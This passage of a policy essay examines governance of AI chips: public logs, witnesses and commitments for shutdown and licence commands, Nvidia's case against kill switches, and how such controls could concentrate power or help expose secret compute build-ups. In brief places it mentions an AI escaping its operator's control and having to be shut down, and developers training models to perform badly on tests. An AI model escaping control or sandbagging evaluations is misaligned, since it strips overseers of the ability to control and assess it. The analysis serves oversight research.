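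Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency. Authorities send their new certificates to public logs, and major browsers reject a certificate that lacks signed timestamps from those logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. Laurie and colleagues note that the logs let the people affected by a false certificate find out about it, but do not prevent an authority from signing one.

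In September 2015, Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it was a test. Investigators found many more improper certificates, and Google's browser eventually stopped accepting the company's certificates.

Logs are of little use if nobody reads them carefully. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare learned that a Croatian certificate authority had issued 12 unauthorized certificates over the previous year and a half for 1.1.1.1, the address of one of Cloudflare's main services. Cloudflare had missed them in the public logs, even though it offers customers a service that monitors those logs.

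### How witnesses catch a double history

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log, showing a chip the version that contains a secret command and everyone else the version without it. Both versions would pass the checks above.

Witnesses make it much harder for the operator to show different versions of the log to different parties. A witness is an independent organization that remembers the last summary it saw and signs a new one only after the operator proves that the new version of the log extends the old. If chips require signatures from four of five witnesses, at least three witnesses would have to sign summaries of two conflicting versions for chips to accept both.

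A contributor to Sigsum, a project that builds logs for digital signatures, points out that a witness's signature shows only that this witness has not seen a second version of the log, not that none exists. Witnesses also don't judge the entries. *Can I Get a Witness Network*, from transparency.dev, explains that a witness to a firmware log could not tell whether an entry was legitimate firmware. People who understand the subject have to check that. For chip commands, they might be chip owners, journalists or rival governments.

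Browsers on different networks can compare the log summaries they receive. But a chip in a data centre receives only what its network delivers, so whoever controls the network could hide the public version of the log from it indefinitely. Witness signatures avoid this problem because they can be sent with the command, and the chip can check them without contacting anyone.

### Commands that work only if logged

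To use such a log, the authorizer would sign a command and submit it to the operator. The operator would add the command to the log and publish a new summary, which the witnesses would sign. The authorizer would then send the chip the command, proof that it is in the log, the summary and the witnesses' signatures. The chip would carry out the command only if every part passed its checks. In a log of a million entries, the proof, summary and signatures would add about a kilobyte to a command.

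Compulsory logging would make it much easier to prove that an approver had not signed an update. If chips ignore unlogged commands, a secret signature has no effect, and anyone can search the log for the commands that do. Chips have to ignore unlogged firmware updates too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that security features built into AI chips face severe, unsolved problems. Those problems matter less when the log protects a chip's owner from the authorizer, because the owner has no reason to break the check, but much more when the owner and authorizer work together, for example to run a favoured company's chips on secret licences.

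Apple already uses the same principle in reverse, with the user's device checking the data centre. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company's devices send data for AI processing only to servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it. If a device finds inconsistencies in the log, Apple says, it withholds the data and alerts the user.

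Meta has a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, with a log that Cloudflare maintains. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and rated two weaknesses in this part as high severity. The system did not enforce the log's separate categories of entry, and outsiders could not check the server software by rebuilding it from source. A chip with the first weakness might obey a shutdown order that was logged only as a test. The auditors also noted that entries did not expire. A chip with this weakness could permanently accept old firmware with a known flaw.

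Compulsory logging also gives more people the power to deny computing. If the log goes offline, or too many witnesses refuse to sign, no chip can renew its licence. Accepting proof from any one of several logs would protect chips if a single log failed. Alternatively, a designer could require proof for shutdowns, slowdowns and firmware updates but not for ordinary renewals, but the authorizer could then license a favoured company's chips in secret.

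### Logs for AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have made more progress on logging what AI systems do than on logging commands to chips. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system called CORDE, which lets an AI agent on a protected server send out a user's data only after confirmation that a log has recorded the exact data, the recipient and the reason.

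The team tested CORDE on an Nvidia H100 with 723 tasks, such as using simulated shopping and music services. Logging added 0.44% to the average time per task, and all 13,402 outgoing requests matched an entry. The log could record almost 880 entries a second, or about 76 million a day. Twenty million chips on weekly licences would need fewer than 3 million entries a day, so the volume of records should not be an obstacle.

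Other proposals cover only part of what a chip log would need. *Right to History* (2026) applies Merkle trees to the actions of AI agents on a computer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes lasting receipts for decisions about what an AI system may do, but it includes no public log or witnesses, so the receipts are only local evidence.

Petrie suggests that a chip's security blocks could attest to the computing they have allowed, creating a record spread across the whole chip. An early network of witnesses monitored the log of the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates for many manufacturers' machines. Nvidia joined the service as a premier member in August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), but membership alone does not put its AI chips' firmware in that log.

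### Refusals that leave no entry

The largest gap in this design is that a log of signed commands doesn't record renewal requests that the authorizer leaves unanswered. Outsiders might notice that a chip's licences had expired, but that could just as well be because the chip was broken or in storage.

To close the gap, owners could send their renewal requests through the log. The authorizer would have to log an answer within 24 hours, either a licence or a signed refusal with a reason. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, already works partly this way. It records every decision on an agent's proposed action, whether approval or refusal, along with the outcome.

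The company with 100,000 chips renews its licences three days early. If the authorizer stops answering, the company's first request becomes overdue after one day, two days before the first chip stops. By the end of the second day, anyone can see that 25,000 requests are overdue.

Requests might also fail to reach the log. A government could cut a data centre's network link, or the log's operator could ignore its messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips frequently send an "all OK" signal, which engineers call a heartbeat, so that someone can investigate any that stop. They proposed this to detect tampering, but heartbeats in a public log would also show when a cluster's messages were no longer being recorded.

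| What happens | Log of commands only | Log of commands, requests, answers and heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| The authorizer ignores a request | No entry | An overdue request |
| The authorizer refuses a request | No entry | A signed refusal with a reason |
| Someone cuts the site's network link | No entry | Missing heartbeats |
| The owner turns chips off for repairs | No entry | Missing heartbeats, unless the owner logs a notice |

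Heartbeats would detect a large shutdown better than a small one. If 0.1% of the company's chips fail to report on a normal day, 100 missing heartbeats mean little. 25,000 missing heartbeats would be obvious, but a shutdown of 50 chips might go unnoticed.

The authorizer could publish a regular signed message, such as a daily count of licences, refusals and shutdown orders. Outsiders could compare the count with the public log. If officials secretly took control of the authorizer, its staff could raise the alarm by not publishing the message, unless the officials forced them to continue or had the signing key themselves.

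### Secret orders and trade secrets

An authority may have good reasons to keep an order secret for a time, such as evidence that came from a spy. It could join the order to a long random number and log a hash of the result, called a commitment. The random number prevents outsiders from identifying the order by hashing guesses such as "stop Amazon's chips". When the authority later publishes the order and the number, anyone can check that they produce the logged hash.

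*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public log for secret surveillance orders in American courts. Judges, investigators and companies would post cryptographic commitments to the log, prove that they had followed the rules while keeping the orders secret, and jointly calculate statistics. The paper's tests suggest that this would run efficiently for the whole federal court system.

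MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* calls a cryptographic commitment an "iron-clad promise" to publish a secret order later. The cryptography prevents officials from changing the order, but it can't make them publish it. A chip could put some pressure on them by rejecting further secret orders until they had published the overdue ones. It would have to keep accepting ordinary licences so that the officials' delay didn't harm the chip's owner.

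Outsiders can count orders from logged commitments even when the commitments are unopened. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Readers have to trust those totals, but they could count the entries themselves if every request had a logged commitment.

A long delay before publication could make the log useless against a quick coup. The log could immediately show when an authority issued an order and roughly how many chips it covered, with only the names and reasons withheld. A secrecy order that barred owners from logging their own requests would again allow the authority to refuse them silently, so a law creating chip licences would also have to protect the right to log.

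A public entry for every licence would show a company's competitors how many chips it was running and how fast it was expanding. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta logs its AI models and system prompts but keeps their contents private, so outsiders can detect a change but can't inspect it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators might get access to detailed records of computing only after a set delay, when the information is less valuable to rivals.

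Chip licences could carry a new code number at each renewal, with only the owner and the authorizer able to link the numbers. The owner could still find its own missing licences, and the public could count the total. If the log held 5 million licences for one week and companies' published figures added up to 4.8 million, 200,000 licences would be unaccounted for.

### Chips that are offline

Sites that keep their machines offline could receive logged commands on a storage device, because a chip can check the proof that a command was logged and the witnesses' signatures without a connection. The chip should also store the last log summary it accepted and require proof that the next summary extends it.

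Requests and heartbeats are harder because they have to leave the site. If a courier collects them once a week, the public may not learn for a week that a cluster has stopped reporting. The authorizer would also need to issue longer-lasting licences, or the chips could stop before anyone knew that their requests had gone unanswered.

### When nobody can punish the abuser

The designers of these logs mostly leave punishment to others. Laurie and colleagues treat responses to a false certificate as outside their specification. In *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency*, a 2025 FOSDEM conference talk, the speaker likewise explains that the aim is to detect misuse of a signing key, not to prevent it or recover from it.

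Certificate logs have been effective largely because browser makers can punish certificate authorities. Mozilla removed StartCom's certificates from Firefox in October 2016 after a series of failures, and the company closed at the start of 2018. Websites could get certificates elsewhere, but chip owners would find it harder to switch authorizers, particularly if the authorizer's public key was built into the silicon.

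Shiina and colleagues assume that a company will avoid any misconduct its users can detect, because it needs their trust. That is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its customers, but a government that expects to stay in power even without its users' trust has much less to lose. For example, governments keep ordering internet shutdowns even though the people they cut off can see it happening.

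A signed log entry would help in a dispute over responsibility, such as the one over Starshield in Ukraine. In that case, it would have shown whose key authorized the speed limit, but not who had pressured the keyholder, and it would not have restored the connection.

The log could also give owners some warning. An owner with two days before the first chips stopped could copy its models to other machines, move essential services to chips without a switch and go to court. During a coup, soldiers and officials who heard that an AI outage was a technical fault could check the log to see whether someone had ordered it. Some might then refuse to cooperate, but only if they could still reach the log and believed it.

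A designer could also make silence ineffective without relying on a court or regulator, by letting a chip run for another month if it receives proof that its request went unanswered for two days. A log sorted by request number can provide that proof, because its operator can show two neighbouring entries with nothing between them. Certificate logs cannot easily prove that an entry is missing. Smuggled chips would also keep running unless the authorizer refused each of them. The authorizer could still shut down the whole fleet by signing 100,000 refusals, if it did not care who knew.

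## Whether these mechanisms raise or lower the concentration of power

Signature rules, baseline rulesets and public logs can make an off-switch harder to abuse. Whether a well-guarded switch is better than no switch still depends on how likely someone is to dominate everyone else by other means.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any shutdown mechanism or registry there is a 10% chance that some group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. A mechanism cuts this to 7%, perhaps by exposing a secret project or stopping captured chips, but it also creates a chance that someone gains such control by capturing the mechanism. The mechanism lowers the total risk only if its capture adds less than the three percentage points it removes elsewhere. Adding two points would bring the total to 9%, while adding four would bring it to 11%.

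Nobody has measured these probabilities, and people disagree about different ones. Opponents of strict control over compute think the risk of capture is large. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to control powerful AI in any case, so they compare the hardware with cruder controls that officials could also abuse. Sastry and colleagues think the effect on concentration of power depends on how much compute a mechanism covers and what safeguards it has.

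### The power needed to run a strict regime

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes one possible strict regime, which would combine hardware that can shut down clusters above a set size, caps on the number of operations, a global compute registry and identity checks on buyers. Whoever ran it could decide which companies and countries were allowed to build advanced AI.

Critics fear that such an authority would be very hard to remove. Its opponents would need computing too, and the authority would decide whether they got any. It would also have to stop every state, including those that refused to take part. The nuclear treaties did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, so the authority would need more intrusive inspections and more force behind them. If countries set it up while their democratic institutions were weakening, its first operators might be the people most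 likely to abuse it. Some critics consider a permanent authoritarian government as bad as the catastrophe the authority was meant to prevent.

Supporters often reply that governments have controlled uranium for decades without any such result. Sastry and colleagues argue that uranium enrichment and AI training are similar because both depend on a scarce physical input and costly facilities, and both have safe and harmful uses. They partly credit nuclear controls for the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism.

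But inspecting AI chips is more intrusive than inspecting uranium. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check an enrichment plant without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have thousands of legitimate uses, so an inspector looking for a forbidden training run has to learn something about what each cluster is computing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that anyone who obtains a released AI model can skip the expensive training, whereas someone with a bomb design still needs the uranium.

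A chip that could detect dangerous work on its own would answer much of this objection, because nobody would have to watch the harmless work. Aarne and Petrie support putting rules into chips but concede that a fully automatic version may be impossible. Misuse often depends on what someone does with a result, which the chip cannot detect. They expect chips to enforce simple limits while people make some of the remaining judgements. The critics' concern about the technology is therefore reasonable, and much of the dispute is about whether to trust the people who would make those judgements.

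Those people might also find new uses for the mechanism. Gomes cites a 2024 argument by Vipra that effective hardware controls would let governments shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including ordinary business computing by a favoured company's competitors. Vipra considers this likely because surveillance tools tend to spread beyond their original purpose, as controls over internet networks have done.

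### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* attributes the company's August 2025 post to its security chief, David Reber. In the post, Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", because an attacker who broke that one control could disable chips everywhere. A flaw in the silicon would also be permanent. The company compares a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

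If Nvidia is right, the shutdown switch could give great power to a thief or a foreign intelligence agency as well as to its official holder. But Nvidia's chips already have a single point of failure, the secret key used to sign firmware. Owners can decline a harmful firmware update, whereas a chip stops by default when its licence expires, so a licence scheme would make a single point of failure considerably more dangerous.

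Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen in with legal permission. Two federal agencies each held half of each copy, an early form of threshold authorization, though both answered to the president. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data officials needed to find the right key, and so use the encryption without the government being able to listen in. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

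The Clipper chip's history supports Nvidia's claims that such systems are hard to build and that customers distrust them. It is weaker evidence that criminals would take over such systems, because the flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control. Nvidia also points out that its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, but a rule limited to data-centre AI chips would not cover most of that equipment.

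Nvidia also has a commercial interest. When Reber wrote the post, the company was hoping to resume sales of its H20 chip in China, where regulators had just questioned it about backdoors. This interest is no reason to dismiss the argument, but Nvidia's own conduct has made it less convincing. The post recommended software that customers use with their knowledge and consent, and in December 2025 Nvidia described its fleet-monitoring tool as optional. Less than a year later, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which is a small example of the spread that Vipra predicts.

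### What governments would do without the hardware

Aarne and Petrie reply that nobody will build anything like flexHEG unless major governments believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. They argue that such governments would try to control AI with whatever tools they had, and that shared hardware could at least make this control more transparent, protect privacy better, and give several countries a say. Petrie and colleagues add that designers could give the power to set a chip's rules to anyone from its owner to a large group of states.

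The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, a crude order that needed no special chips, partly supports them.

But existing powers are less complete than that episode suggests. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which an AI system escapes its operator's control and has to be stopped by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully. Officials would have to find the machines and, if the companies refused to help, probably go to court. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

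A licence-based off-switch would work regardless of how a site got its electricity, though shutdown might take days. It would therefore give officials a power they now lack, which they could use against an escaped AI or a political opponent. Colgan and colleagues complain that policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that even who should decide remains dangerously unclear.

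Aarne and Petrie's argument also assumes that the new hardware would at least partly replace cruder controls. Suppose the cruder controls add three points of capture risk, while the hardware adds four but lowers other risks by three. Replacing the controls with the hardware would raise capture risk by one point and lower total risk by two. Keeping both would raise capture risk by four points and total risk by one. Governments seldom give up one power because they have gained another, so a law that introduced the hardware would also have to repeal some of the older controls.

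### Balance-of-power guarantees and mutual vetoes

Aarne and Petrie think flexHEG could also prevent one country from dominating the others. If AI speeds up its own development, a leading state might get so far ahead that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer deter it. Rivals who expected this might attack first. Aarne and Petrie describe several forms of balance-of-power guarantee, an arrangement that keeps any major state from getting too far ahead.

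| Guarantee | How it would limit a lead | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Chips verify or enforce limits on model size, data or operations | Better algorithms still produce better models |
| Cap on total compute | States track chip production and limit the data centres each can have | States must agree on how much each may have |
| Cap on ability | Chips verify a model's test results | Developers may train models to do badly on tests |
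| Shared models | Other states can run the leader's model privately but cannot copy it | Automatic sharing probably needs a trusted go-between |
| Mutual veto | Each bloc can disable much of the others' compute or block new kinds of training run | States could use the veto for blackmail |
| Joint project | All frontier development takes place in one international project | States must give up their own projects |

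The cap on total compute would not need flexHEG chips, and the joint project would need them mainly to check that nobody was working outside it.

States would rarely use a mutual veto, but a lagging state would threaten to use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to plans in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, except that the veto relies on licences rather than explosives.

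A veto does not make the two sides equal. Suppose one bloc has 60 units of compute, another has 25, and each can disable 90% of the other's chips. If both do so, they are left with 6 and 2.5 units, and the first still has 2.4 times as much as the second. The weaker bloc's threat depends on the leader having more to lose from a shutdown, which may not be true if the leader has already used its AI to build weapons.

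Leading states would prefer to offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, in which they keep their lead but promise not to build technology that threatens other states' survival, such as a defence that makes those states' nuclear weapons useless. Such promises would be hard to verify, especially for weapons nobody has thought of yet. By the time such a weapon appeared, the lagging states would have lost most of their bargaining power, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that lagging states may press for a balance of power early.

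All these guarantees divide power among the states that negotiate them. Three blocs with vetoes could stop one another from dominating the world, but together they could decide who trained advanced AI anywhere. Each government would also gain more control over its own companies and citizens. A treaty with these guarantees could therefore make power less concentrated among major states but more concentrated within them.

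### When breaking an agreement would pay

The guarantees are useful only if states keep to them. In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival states, one condition determines whether a state gains by secretly breaking an agreement first.

They give the present balance of power a value of 1. U(W) is the value of winning the AI race, and P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both states. P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it breaks the agreement first. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth zero, so the expected value of breaking the agreement is the value of winning multiplied by the chances of avoiding catastrophe and of winning. A state does better by keeping the agreement if:

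U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, the chance of winning has to be below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. They think a higher chance would be very unlikely if violations were detected quickly.

They support the 10% figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the 5% to 10% because the survey question also covered futures in which states cooperate.

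The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning at which breaking the agreement pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

Aarne and Petrie say a state might value winning at 2 to 10 if it cared about territory and resources in proportion to their size. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a ruler who expected to gain enormous personal power might value winning at 4 when most citizens would value it at about 1. That ruler would then break the agreement even with a poor chance of success.

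One of the paper's shortcuts is wrong. Aarne and Petrie write that an agreement is stable, whatever the chance of winning, if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). But setting the chance of winning to 100% in their own condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 4, the correct threshold is 75%, not 25%. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 example.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that counting defeat as equal to catastrophe is a weak assumption. If defeat were worth half as much as the present balance, the 74% in the main example would fall to 61%, and breaking the agreement would be more tempting. If defeat stayed at zero and catastrophe counted as −1, the 74% would instead rise to 81%.

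The condition also leaves out each state's fear that its rival will break the agreement first. Suppose a state that breaks first has a 70% chance of winning, and the other figures stay as in the main example. Breaking first is worth about 0.95, less than keeping the agreement. But a state that waits while its rival breaks the agreement gets only 0.41, and if both break it at once, each gets 0.68. A state would therefore do better to break the agreement if it saw more than a 17% chance that its rival was about to. If faster detection cut the first breaker's chance of winning to 60%, that threshold would rise to 58%. Reliable inspections can therefore prevent a race that neither side wants.

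A state that is already ahead may never join the agreement. If it had an 80% chance of winning the race and the risk of catastrophe were 10%, it would expect a payoff of 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. It would join if it believed the risk was above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made up the difference.

### Scope, safeguards and time

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, call control over compute a "double-edged sword" and say that some things are better left ungoverned. All three also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, which proposes that controls exclude consumer devices and small clusters and reveal as little private information as possible. It also proposes that governments use controls only against harms too large for later punishment to remedy, and review the thresholds at least once a year.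 Under its proposals, judges, independent inspectors and protected whistleblowers should be able to check the officials in charge.

A high compute threshold exempts nearly everyone from these mechanisms. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $100 million, far more than a university laboratory could spend. They also wrote that control over computing was "fairly widely distributed" at the time. Five American companies now own most of the world's AI compute, which makes the effect of a new mechanism harder to predict. A mechanism that restrained all five equally could reduce their power over everyone else, but one that let officials favour a single company could concentrate power further.

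As algorithms improve, dangerous abilities will require less compute, and regulators must either lower any compute threshold and watch more people or let the abilities spread. Ansari cites a warning by Puri that thresholds low enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. Sastry and colleagues would keep the scope narrow and use the time this gives to prepare defences. A government frightened by a recent attack might lower the threshold instead.

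How long a mechanism lasts may matter as much as its scope. Suppose it has a 0.2% chance of capture each year, and its three-point benefit comes entirely in the first five years, while AI is changing fastest. If it ended after five years, capture would add about one point and the total risk would fall from 10% to 8%. If it lasted 20 years, capture would add almost four points and the total would rise to about 11%. Repealing the law would not by itself disable the mechanism in chips already sold.

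### Who would hold the mechanism

Ansari argues that better engineering alone cannot settle the political objections. Remote shutdown would give most control to the few states that produce advanced chips, at present mainly the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a common model for AI treaties, but it inspects nuclear sites with their governments' consent and has no power to turn off a reactor remotely. Countries with little computing of their own would have the least influence over the rules.

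Gomes is more hopeful, and argues that because chip production is already concentrated, hardware controls would move that concentration rather than create it. If several countries and independent auditors could inspect the controls, they could check compliance at a point where a few companies already have great power. Gomes thinks this requires open standards that work on every maker's chips. A system owned by one company or country would make others more dependent on it.

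Large AI companies may welcome strict rules, because they have the lawyers to meet licensing requirements that would ruin a start-up. Heim and colleagues also warn that companies could try to capture the regulator. A mechanism could therefore concentrate power in an industry even if no one uses it to shut down a chip.

### Whether visibility would expose a secret build-up

Registries and location checks carry less risk of capture than an off-switch because they can't stop a chip. Their benefit depends on whether they would reveal someone secretly gathering enough compute to dominate others.

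These mechanisms have not yet reliably raised or lowered the concentration of power. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony said that Fleet Intelligence helps detect smuggling but that no company can stop it alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips together have nearly as much computing power as the world's largest site. But nobody has shown that they are in one place, and scattered chips are much less useful for frontier training.

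Watching how clusters behave may help. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, across ten kinds of model. But the cloud operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users who disguise their work. Even 95% may be too low when forbidden projects are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were forbidden and the software misclassified 5% of both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag 95 forbidden jobs and 495 permitted ones.

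Developers can also divide their work. A RAND analysis cited by Ansari found that training BLOOM, an older language model, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 10,000 such jobs. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so there was little network traffic to detect. These projects are far below the frontier, and for now a secret attempt to lead in AI would probably still need sites large enough for outsiders to detect. Ansari warns that outsiders could lose this advantage within a decade.

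A more dangerous build-up might take place on clusters that everyone already knows about. Suppose a company uses 600,000 of its million registered chips to serve customers. If it quietly moved half of those 600,000 to developing a model for its own use, its registry entry would not change. Receipts from flexHEG chips could reveal the move, but only if it had to show them to someone outside the company.

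A government could do the same with its own clusters while monitoring everyone else's. Exposing that would require getting the records to people the government does not control, such as opposition legislators or inspectors from a rival state.
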